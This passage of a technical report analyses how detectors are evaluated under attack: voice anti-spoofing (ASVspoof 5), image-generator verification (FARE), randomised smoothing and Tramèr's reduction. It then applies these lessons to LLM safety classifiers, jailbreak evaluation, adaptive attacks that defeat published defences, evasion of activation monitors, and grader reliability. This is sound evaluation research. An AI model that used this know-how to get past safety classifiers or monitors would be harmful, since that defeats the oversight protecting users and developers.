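The training and development sets contain eight attacks each, and the evaluation set contains 16 others. Six of these are speech synthesisers, three convert one person's voice into another's, and seven are adversarial attacks that add Malafide, Malacopula or both to a clone. Contributors optimised their attacks on the surrogates to varying degrees (Wang, 2026). The organisers also compressed many recordings, as a telephone network or website would.

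Teams competed on spoofing detection alone (Track 1) and on complete verification (Track 2). In the closed condition they could train only on the challenge data, while the open condition allowed outside data and pre-trained speech models. The three best Track 1 entries in each condition were:

| Entry | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed condition** | | | |
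| T32 | 0.244 | 0.996 | 8.6% |
| T47 | 0.266 | 0.338 | 9.2% |
| T24 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 10.4% |
| **Open condition** | | | |
| T45 | 0.075 | 1.000 | 2.6% |
| T36 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 3.4% |
| T27 | 0.094 | 0.138 | 3.4% |

The organisers ranked entries by minimum cost, but at the threshold fixed in advance, both winners were about as useful as a detector that accepts everything. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems gave scores between 0 and 1, all above the threshold of $-0.64$, so they accepted every recording. The organisers had encouraged but not required log-likelihood ratios, and rescaling the scores would probably remove most of the loss. Still, 15 of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of 1 or more. If the organisers had ranked by actual cost, T24 and T27 would have won.

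The results also show that earlier detectors performed poorly against new attacks. Systems that included AASIST had equal error rates below 1.5% against spoofs when Shim and colleagues tested them on the 2019 data. On ASVspoof 5, AASIST's equal error rate was 29%, even though the organisers had retrained it on the new training data. Combining it with a verifier in Track 2 lowered the detection cost only from 0.687 to 0.681.

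Even the best detector, T45, may be impractical at a strict operating point. Its equal error rate is 2.6%. If its scores for real and spoofed speech were Gaussian with equal variances, limiting accepted spoofs to 1% would mean rejecting 6% of real speech, and limiting them to 0.1% would mean rejecting 21%. The true rates depend on the tails of the distributions. The Track 1 evaluation set was large enough for them to have been reported, since it contains 542,086 spoofed recordings, or about 34,000 for each attack.

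In Track 2 the organisers used the a-DCF. They assumed that 94.05% of trials are genuine, 0.95% are zero-effort impostors and 5% are spoofs, with a cost of 1 for a miss and 10 for either false accept. After normalisation this gives

$$1.58\,P_{\text{miss}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{fa,non}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{fa,spf}}$$

The lowest minimum cost was 0.281 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one. With these weights, accepting ordinary impostors adds very little to the cost. A system that detected every spoof but accepted every live human voice would cost 0.16, which would have won the closed condition and come seventh in the open one. A system that made no other errors could accept up to 47% of impostors without exceeding the winning open cost of 0.076. The winner surely accepted far fewer, but readers cannot confirm this from the a-DCF alone, so papers should always report the three error rates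 beside the cost.

The single cost also pools all 16 attacks, contrary to the ISO rule. If each attack supplied the same number of trials, an attack that always succeeded would add 6.25 percentage points to the share of accepted spoofs and 0.053 to the cost. A system could therefore score 0.076 even if one of the attacks always succeeded.

The challenge's later results suggest that the averages hide weaknesses. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) review the entries of 53 teams in a second paper called *ASVspoof 5*. They find that many entries work well overall but do worse under adversarial attacks and on recordings compressed by a neural network.

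### Attacks that cannot adapt

ASVspoof 5 improves on most tests of image detectors. It evaluates every team with the same error penalties and the same attacks, and the organisers withhold the attacks in the evaluation set. The attacks come from people with no stake in the defence, who have less reason than a developer testing their own detector to stop at the first attack that fails.

However, at least seven of the 16 evaluation attacks modify an attack from the development set, for example by adding Malafide to it. Teams could use that set to build their systems, so these attacks were not entirely new to them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists partly undisclosed attack methods among the limitations of ASVspoof 5, because they make the results harder to reproduce.

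More fundamentally, only the defenders could adapt. In the first phase of the challenge, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their results on part of the evaluation set. The attackers never learned how their recordings performed against any entry and could not revise them. They had only the surrogates, so the adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5 are transfer attacks. Malacopula worked best on the verifier used to optimise it, so attacks optimised directly against the entries would probably have succeeded more often. The imbalance grows with time, because the recordings stay the same while developers learn what is in them. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* still used the Track 2 data in 2025.

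How much an attacker would gain by adapting to the verifier depends on what the attacker can change. Das and colleagues list one experiment in which researchers trained a voice converter with a verifier's scores as feedback, and the equal error rate rose only from 29.3% to 30.7%. They also list a white-box attack, designed to survive playback in a room, that reached a success rate of about 90%.

Defenders of recorded tests can reply that few real attackers have such access. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) finds that adversarial perturbations often fail when played through a loudspeaker in a room, while attackers can easily produce cloned voices in quantity without knowing the system. On this view, a collection of clones is a fair sample of the attacks a bank will face. But the survey's examples of real fraud give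 this view only limited support. In 2019, fraudsters used a cloned voice to persuade an energy executive to transfer €220,000, and in 2024 a video call with fake colleagues cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Both frauds deceived employees, so they show that cloning is easy and convincing, but not how often clones get past a verifier. Attackers also avoid the difficulty of playing perturbations in a room when they can feed sound directly into a telephone line, as Track 2 assumes.

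Laboratories that test physical products can adapt their attacks to some extent, because they have the device and can improve a mask until it works. ASVspoof's organisers could not adapt attacks to the entries, because teams uploaded their scores but not their systems. A future challenge could require a working copy of each system and give attackers time with it. For now, the acceptance rate for the most successful recorded attack is best read as a minimum for an informed attacker, who can always use that attack and may find a better one.

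## Training and certifying scores that resist manipulation

Developers who attack their own system can use the attacks to improve it. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data and keeps renewing them as the network changes. For a detector that gives attacks high scores, each round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary inputs and a batch of attacks.
2. For each attack, use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the version within the perturbation budget that scores lowest, since the system is most likely to accept that one.
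3. Adjust the network to lower the scores of the ordinary inputs and raise those of the altered attacks.

With $\ell$ for the training loss, and labels of 0 for ordinary inputs and 1 for attacks, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{ordinary}}\big[\ell(s_\theta(x), 0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{attack}}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \ell(s_\theta(x'), 1)\Big]$$

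The developer has to set the threshold after adversarial training, because training also changes the scores of ordinary inputs. At a strict operating point, this change can cancel the benefit. In the earlier example of a safety classifier, harmless exchanges score $N(0,1)$, attacks score $N(3,1)$, and the attacker can lower a score by 1. Suppose adversarial training halves the attacker's effect to 0.5 but raises the standard deviation of the harmless scores to 1.2. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection under attack improves from 64% to 70%. At a 0.1% rate, it falls from 14% to 11%, because the threshold has to rise from 3.09 to 3.71.

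In practice, training on attacks does reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the two-network detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the classifier was 93% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the second network, a copy then trained on attacks, was only 86% accurate. Their experiments also show that the search in step 2 should concentrate on passing the threshold. When they stopped requiring attacks to also imitate the internal activations of ordinary images, the detector accepted 51% of attacks on CIFAR-10, down from 57%, although the second network became less accurate on ordinary images.

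An older method built the threshold into the training. Standard adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label with high confidence everywhere within the budget, and attackers can often succeed with changes just outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead taught the network to become less confident as the change $\delta$ grows. The training target puts a weight of

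$$\lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

on the right label and spreads the rest evenly over all classes. With $\rho = 10$, a change of a tenth of the budget leaves a weight of 0.35, and a change of half the budget leaves 0.001. The system then rejects any input on which the network is not confident enough, with the threshold set to reject at most 1% of the ordinary images that the network classifies correctly. The attacks used in training maximise confidence in a wrong class, which is exactly what an attacker needs to get past this threshold.

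Stutz and colleagues trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and report that robustness also improved against larger changes and against attacks that limit the change in other ways. But the robustness of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector mostly did not carry over to attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change.

### FARE, a verifier for image generators

A company might have an image generator certified and later quietly replace it with a cheaper one. Customers and auditors can usually query the service but can't inspect the model behind it. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a verifier that checks whether a single image came from the certified generator. A false alarm occurs when the verifier rejects an image from the certified generator, and a false accept occurs when it passes an image from a replacement.

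FARE cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a network scores each square for how unlike the certified generator's output it is. The score of the whole image is the average of the ten highest:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_{(i)}$$

where $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the scores of the squares. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 squares. Averaging all of them would dilute traces that appear in only a few, while using only the highest would let one odd square decide the result.

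The network's first layer removes most of the picture's content. Each of its filters has a weight of −1 at the centre and other weights that add up to 1, so it predicts a pixel from its neighbours and passes on only the error. In a smooth patch of sky, the error is close to zero. The layer's output is mostly the fine pattern that a generator leaves in its images.

The verifier accepts an image if its score is at or below a threshold. Yao and Juarez set this threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on 10,000 held-out images from the certified generator.

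Training is difficult because the auditor has no images from the replacement. A network that saw only certified images could give everything the same low score. Yao and Juarez therefore make two kinds of counterexample from the certified images themselves:

- Near-boundary squares are certified squares with a tiny change. PGD chooses the change that makes the square look most certified to the current network, and the network then learns to flag the result.
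- Contradiction examples are certified images after blurring, added noise, JPEG compression, or cropping and enlarging. The auditor's contract with the provider forbids undeclared processing, so the network learns to flag these as well.

The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$. Its terms cover the certified squares, the near-boundary squares and the contradiction examples, respectively. For the first 2,000 rounds, the network trains only on the certified squares, which makes later training more stable.

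The near-boundary squares differ from a provider's attacks. The provider starts from an image that the replacement generated and changes it until it passes, whereas FARE trains on altered certified images. FARE's changes are also much smaller. Their Euclidean size is between 0.03 and 0.036, or about 0.14 of a brightness level (out of 255) per value when spread over a square's 3,072 colour values. In the white-box test, the attacker may change every value by about six levels. The training therefore tightens the boundary around certified images but does not include the attack itself.

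### Detection at strict thresholds

The table shows what share of images from replacement generators FARE detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, first for the full method and then with one or both kinds of counterexample removed. The last column shows the best result among six other methods that also trained only on certified images.

| Replacement | Full method | No near-boundary squares | No contradiction examples | Neither | Best other method |
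|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another face generator from a pool of 12 | 99.4% | 76.6% | 68.1% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| Another generator in place of Stable Diffusion | 99.5% | 28.8% | 65.8% | 1.0% | 18.4% |
| StyleGAN with different training | 96.4% | 79.3% | 88.9% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Another version of Stable Diffusion | 92.6% | 35.3% | 72.1% | 1.6% | 18.3% |

A detector that guessed at random would flag 1% of images at this threshold. Without any counterexamples, FARE comes close to this, which is unsurprising because it then has only one class to learn from. The columns with one kind of counterexample removed show that the near-boundary squares matter most for Stable Diffusion, where the replacements are hard to tell from the certified generator. The network's design is just as important in those two scenarios. Detection fell to about 8% in both with an unconstrained first layer, and to 10% and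 7% with whole images instead of squares.

Some cases are harder to detect than the average. When version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion replaced version 1.4, FARE detected 86% of images. A provider can also keep the certified model but save computation by running it for fewer of the steps that turn noise into a picture. Reducing the steps from 20 to 10 cut the time per image by 46% and the estimated energy by 42%, and FARE caught 81% of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made this way. It caught 98% when the number of steps fell to five, but those images also matched their prompts less well. FARE was therefore worse at detecting the reduction that customers are less likely to notice.

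Detection falls at stricter limits, and Yao and Juarez recover most of it by testing several images together:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StyleGAN with different training** | | | |
| One image | 96.4% | 89.9% | 71.5% |
| Average score of five images | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| **Another version of Stable Diffusion** | | | |
| One image | 92.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% |
| Average score of five images | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.3% |

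The 0.1% column is only approximate, because a calibration set of 10,000 images leaves the true false-alarm rate uncertain. FARE's detection rate also fell more than a simple model predicts, from 92.6% at 1% false alarms to 62% at 0.1%. If both sets of scores were Gaussian with equal variances, it would have fallen only to 75%. Either the certified scores have a heavy upper tail or a few pairs of generators do much worse than average. In either case, evaluators can't safely infer performance at 0.1% from a result at 1%.

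Averaging the scores of five images works because the random variation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ while the difference between the generators stays the same. This assumes that all five images came from the replacement. Yao and Juarez concentrate on single images partly because a provider could mix certified and uncertified output. In the Gaussian model, if one image in five were replaced, the average would exceed its 0.1% threshold only 8% of the time. Using the highest of the five scores, with its own threshold, would catch 59% of such batches. When all five images were replaced, the highest score did only slightly worse than the average (97.2% against 98.3% for Stable Diffusion), so it is probably the better rule if the provider might mix its output.

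### What the attacker's budget should measure

Yao and Juarez also attacked FARE with full knowledge of the network and its threshold. They used PGD to lower the score of images that FARE had detected, changing each colour value by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful only if the altered image also looked much like the original, with an LPIPS below 0.05. LPIPS is a measure of visual difference that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images. On the StyleGAN variants, the success rate depended almost entirely on this second limit:

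| LPIPS limit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| None | 78% |

The limit of 0.025 per colour value applied throughout. With no LPIPS limit, FARE would detect only about 22% of replaced images under attack, compared with 96% without an attack.

The figure of 0.67% is best read as a minimum, even for an attacker who accepts both limits, because PGD minimised only the detector's score. Yao and Juarez measured LPIPS afterwards, and fewer than one in a hundred of the images that got past the threshold happened to meet the 0.05 limit. An informed attacker would also search for a small LPIPS, for instance by working on whichever condition is currently unmet, as in the selective attack by Bryniarski and colleagues.

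This attacker also probably does not need to respect the LPIPS limit. The limit applies to the difference between the altered image and the one that the replacement generator first produced, but the customer receives only the altered image. The provider needs that image to look good, which it can do without resembling the earlier version. Since no colour value moves by more than six brightness levels, the most visible result may be faint noise. A limit on the quality of the final image would describe this attacker better, and it would probably allow a success rate well above 0.67%.

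The attack assumes more access than Yao and Juarez expect a provider to have. Under the same LPIPS limit of 0.05, a provider that could only submit images and see whether FARE accepted them succeeded 0.14% of the time after 5,000 queries per image. Yao and Juarez did not test attacks that train a substitute for the verifier or modify the generator itself.

The same researchers had already shown how easily an attacker can forge a generator's traces. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked 14 methods that use such traces, called fingerprints, to decide which of 12 generators made an image. A forgery succeeded if the method attributed the image to another generator that the attacker had picked at random. When the attacker had full knowledge of the method and the same limit of 0.025 per colour value, forgeries succeeded more than 97% of the time against four of the methods,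 including 99.8% against one of them, and between 3% and 58% of the time against the other ten. The average LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference between images, was below 0.03 for every method.

These rates are not directly comparable with FARE's. The earlier methods have no threshold and always choose one of 12 known generators, so a forged image only has to resemble its target more than it resembles any of the other 11. The fingerprint study also tried six step sizes on each image and counted a success if any of them worked, while the attack on FARE used one step size with five random restarts. Still, the comparison shows that a limit of 0.025 per colour value allows many forgeries with a low LPIPS. FARE seems harder to fool than the weakest fingerprints, but measuring the difference would require attacking it with a search that also keeps the LPIPS low.

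The fingerprint study also shows that white-box figures can understate a method's vulnerability. One method, which measures deviations in an image's frequencies, was relatively robust to attackers with full knowledge, who removed its fingerprint only 31% of the time. But an attacker who trained a substitute classifier removed it 71% of the time, and shrinking and enlarging the image worked 69% of the time. An informed attacker can use these attacks too, so the method's true vulnerability is at least 71%. The white-box attack was weaker because it had to approximate the method's gradient.

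### The randomised-smoothing certificate

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better search would still find a way past the detector. Randomised smoothing, which Yao and Juarez suggested in their fingerprint study as a way to strengthen accurate methods, can rule this out for small changes. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the detector on every noisy copy and uses the share that it flags as a new score. Let $p(x)$ be that share for an input $x$ when each value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$, with a Euclidean size of at most $\epsilon$, then

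$$p(x+\delta) \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This holds for any detector, however complicated. The proof looks for the worst possible one:

1. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$ before the change and on $x+\delta$ after it. Of all detectors that flag a share $p$ of the first distribution, we want the one that flags the smallest share of the second.
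2. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that detector flags the points whose probability under the second distribution is lowest relative to the first. For a noisy copy $y$, the ratio of the two densities is $\exp\big(\delta \cdot (y-x)/\sigma^2 - \lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)\big)$. It depends only on how far $y$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, so the worst detector flags everything up to some distance $c$ in that direction.
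3. Before the change, distances in that direction follow $N(0,\sigma^2)$. To flag a share $p$, the detector needs $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.
4. After the change, the distances follow $N(\lVert\delta\rVert,\sigma^2)$, so the share below $c$ is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$. This is smallest when the attacker uses the whole budget.

For example, suppose the detector flags 99% of noisy copies and the attacker can make a change of size $\epsilon = \sigma$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, the detector must still flag at least $\Phi(1.33)$, or 91%, after the change. The guarantee falls to 63% for a change of size $2\sigma$ and 25% for $3\sigma$.

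To turn this into a decision, the system flags an input when $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the developer sets on ordinary inputs with the order-statistic rule. An attack is certain to be caught if $p(x)$ was high enough beforehand:

$$p(x) > \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(t) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

| Threshold $t$ | Share flagged before the change that guarantees detection, for $\epsilon = \sigma$ |
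|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.96% |

The example input, with 99% of its copies flagged, is therefore safe at a threshold of 90% but not at 99%. A stricter false-alarm limit usually means a higher $t$, so the guarantee covers fewer attacks.

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the smoothed score, measured as $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. This limit does not depend on the strength of any attack used in testing. In the safety-classifier example, lowering the score by 1 reduced detection to 14% at 0.1% false alarms. If those were smoothed scores and the budget were $\epsilon = \sigma$, 14% would be the guaranteed minimum detection rate against every attack within the budget. The same argument applies to an attacker trying to raise a voice verifier's score. If the verifier accepts 0.1% of the noisy copies of an impostor's recording,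 a change of size $\sigma$ could raise that share to at most 1.8%.

The guarantee's false-alarm limit is statistical and holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the calibration set. The certificate holds for each input regardless of the population, but it covers only attacks that start from that input. The minimum detection rate therefore still depends on having a realistic sample of unaltered attacks.

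An evaluator also has to estimate the share $p$ from a sample of noisy copies. They need about 6,800 copies, all flagged, to claim the 99.96% in the last row of the table with 95% confidence. The deployed system also has to run the detector many times on every input.

The size of the attacker's budget is a more serious problem. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and changing each by 0.025 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11. Even with heavy noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 44, which makes the guarantee worthless. At that noise level, if 99% of an input's noisy copies are flagged, the guaranteed share falls to 50% at a distance of 0.58, or a third of a brightness level per colour value. FARE also seems poorly suited to smoothing, because its contradiction examples train it to reject certified images with noise of only two brightness levels, which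 disturbs the traces it relies on.

Smoothing is better suited to watermarks, which developers design to survive noise. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) compares an ordinary watermark detector with a smoothed one on images from Stable Diffusion. As JPEG compression became stronger, the ordinary detector eventually missed 25% of watermarks, while the smoothed one missed almost none. Attackers who could only query the detector always managed to remove or forge the watermark eventually, but for the same number of queries, they needed larger changes against the smoothed detector. Under white-box attacks, the smoothed detector made fewer errors once the changes were large enough to matter. These improvements were measured experimentally and are separate from the certificate.

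### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many developers add a detector because they assume that noticing an attack is easier than classifying the altered input correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that it can't be much easier, unless robust classifiers are easier to build when their running time is unlimited.

A classifier that can reject inputs is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr converts such a classifier into one that never rejects an input and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier first runs the original. If the original accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier returns the original's label. Otherwise,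 it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the original accepts, and returns the original's label for that image.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$.

1. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it.
2. Whatever the search finds lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so by the triangle inequality it lies within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$.
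3. Within that distance the original system gives only the right label or a rejection. The image found was accepted, so its label is right.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search is the slow part, because nobody knows an efficient way to check a neural network on every image within a given distance.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if the system rejects every input within $\epsilon/2$ of another input that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject more ordinary images, since it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

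Tramèr used the result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100% to get a minimum for the claimed robust accuracy. He then compared this with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. A few of the claims are listed below, with the accuracy of the best classifiers as of 2021.

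| Detector | Data | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per value | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 Euclidean | at least 56% | 10% |
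| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017 | ImageNet | 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |

None of the twelve papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, so their attacks were most likely too weak. Most tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Raghuram and colleagues did use an adaptive attack, but they claimed at least 74% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker whose budget exceeded the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker can turn one digit into another. Later attacks, including those in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke many of the fourteen.

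The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for a strict operating point. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data was about 79% accurate under attack at 4/255 per value. Suppose a detector has a 0.1% false-alarm rate at 8/255, and its classifier makes errors on 5% of ordinary images. If the detector missed fewer than about 16% of attacks, it would imply a classifier more accurate at 4/255 than the best one. The detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far is far from this limit. Its false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier with about 30% accuracy at 4/255, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt their figures.

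Certified systems, whose claims are proven, fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was 39% accurate at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector was 37% accurate at 8/255. The figures were 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

The argument extends to a verifier that only has to prevent false accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts a genuine input and rejects an impostor however an attacker changes it within $\epsilon$. A second verifier could accept an input whenever the first accepts anything within $\epsilon/2$ of it. By the same three steps, the second verifier would still accept the genuine input and reject the impostor after an attacker changed either by up to $\epsilon/2$. It would therefore also withstand attempts to get genuine inputs refused, though it may be too slow to use.

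Under the reduction, a detector may still cover twice the distance that a classifier can, and it may run quickly even though the classifier built from it can't. Unlimited computing time might also make robust classifiers easier to build, in which case a strong detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this but has no proof. His reason is that adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the shortage is of data rather than computing power.

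The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the adjoining pixels an attacker has replaced, does not satisfy it, and neither does LPIPS, which sums squared differences. The reduction also sets no limit on how well a detector can recognise a cloned voice or a silicone mask, because neither starts as a small change to an impostor's own sample.

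## What changes when the classifier judges text for safety

A disguised harmful request poses the same problem for a safety classifier as a cloned voice does for a verifier. Someone has worded it so that the classifier will not recognise what it asks for. The three kinds of trial from voice and face verification therefore have counterparts in text:

| Verifier | Safety classifier | Possible error |
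|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort impostor | Harmful request in plain words | False accept |
| Spoofing attack | Disguised harmful request | False accept |
| Genuine speaker | Legitimate request | False alarm |

A test that uses only plain harmful requests has the same weakness as one that uses only zero-effort impostors, because nobody in either test tries to deceive the system. The ISO rule for fakes also makes sense here, so an evaluator who tries several kinds of disguise should report the success rate of the most successful kind, not the average.

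The ISO distinction between the detector's errors and those of the whole system also applies to safety classifiers. A disguised request can get past the classifier and still get a refusal or a useless answer from the language model behind it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 disguised requests get past the classifier, and the model gives harmful answers that the attacker can use to 60 of those 300. The classifier misses 30% of attacks, but the attack success rate against the whole system is 6%. A company that wants to put the same classifier in front of another model needs the 30% figure, because the other model may refuse less often.

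Attacks on verifiers and on language models differ in how success is judged. Nobody disputes whether a verifier admitted the right person, but somebody has to read a language model's answer and decide whether it is harmful.

### No agreed perturbation budget

For images, the perturbation budget keeps attacks meaningful. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the new label would be correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the developer of a language model wants it never to give harmful answers, whatever the request looks like. Any text that obtains one can therefore count as an attack, however long or strange it is, so researchers have no common limit under which to compare attacks or defences.

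A valid attack must therefore meet a requirement on the answer rather than the input: it must still obtain useful harmful content. Similarly, altered malware must still do its damage. Getting back harmful text that the attacker supplied doesn't count, because the attacker gains nothing. Avoiding a refusal isn't enough either, although Rando and colleagues note that many automated evaluations count it as a success. Usefulness is hard to judge, and people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

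Several methods developed for images do not carry over to text because they depend on a budget, a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. Randomised smoothing guarantees detection only for changes up to a given size, Tramèr's proof requires a measure of distance between inputs, and the binarisation test places its examples at the edge of the budget. The methods for setting a threshold still apply because they use only the scores of ordinary inputs.

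Researchers could restore a budget by artificially limiting attackers, for example to small changes in a sentence. Rando and colleagues recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work, but they acknowledge the opposing view that unlimited attackers are the real threat and research should address them directly. Both kinds of research seem worthwhile, as long as nobody presents robustness within an artificial limit as protection against real attackers.

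Some researchers think safety is an easier problem than image classification because the model only has to avoid certain answers, not label every input correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, which makes it hard to define what counts as revealing it and to check that a model never does.

### Why a failed gradient search is weak evidence

Searching for an adversarial text is harder than searching for an adversarial image, even though there are fewer candidates. A passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible versions, far fewer than the $3^{3072}$ combinations of small changes to a CIFAR-10 image. But an attacker can move a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, while words have no intermediate values. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to the numbers that represent a word, so it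 is often wrong about the large change of replacing the word. Rounding to the nearest real word can also change the score completely, whereas an attacker on images can ignore rounding because it barely alters the picture.

Rando and colleagues describe gradient-based search over text as so inefficient that it is close to random search, and they report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A failed gradient attack on an image classifier is a reason to look for gradient masking, but attacks on text often fail even when the system is vulnerable. Suppose a search fails against every robust classifier and also against 90% of vulnerable ones. An evaluator who initially thought a classifier was equally likely to be robust or vulnerable should put the chance of robustness at only 53% after a failed search. If the search failed against just 5% of vulnerable classifiers,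 the chance would be 95%.

Full access to the model is therefore not enough for a strong test. Evaluators also need attackers, including people, who adapt to the defence by other means. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers mostly reported success rates near zero. Monitors that read a model's internal activations can fail in the same way. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a white-box attack removed the benefit of using such a monitor to choose between a model's answers.

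Developers of commercial systems update them without notice and combine several safeguards in one product, so outside researchers may not know which version they tested and may be unable to repeat the result.

### The grader as part of the measurement

Large evaluations produce more answers than people can read, so researchers usually have another language model decide which attacks succeeded. Papers call this model a judge, but this report uses "grader" to distinguish it from the safety classifier under test. A grader makes a false positive when it counts a failed attack as a success, and a miss when it counts a successful attack as a failure.

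The grader and the defence can also share a weakness. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence whose output filter resembles the grader may get a near-perfect result without being effective, because the harmful answers that pass the filter are the ones the grader also misses.

Recent comparisons with human labels give different estimates of how accurate graders are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into parts and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

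A grader with high accuracy can still report many false successes, though. On the set that contained no outright refusals, a grader called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successful attacks. These figures imply 55 correct flags, 30 wrong ones and 18 misses among 330 answers. Although more than a third of its flags were wrong, the grader would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the misses partly offset the wrong flags.

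Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found much worse performance. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the four graders they tested averaged below 60% accuracy. Moving the threshold did not help much, since the AUC of one grader ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on one of the models.

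The disagreement probably arises because Schwinn and colleagues gave people only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removes the clear refusals, which are easy to grade, and keeps harmless answers that had fooled StrongREJECT. The result means that running another grader is a poor way to check reported successes, but not that graders are no better than chance over a whole evaluation. Voting among graders isn't a reliable check either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

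It is unclear how many of StrongREJECT's flags were right. The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more plausible, because the paper also reports that labels became rarer as the level of harm rose. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the flags were right.

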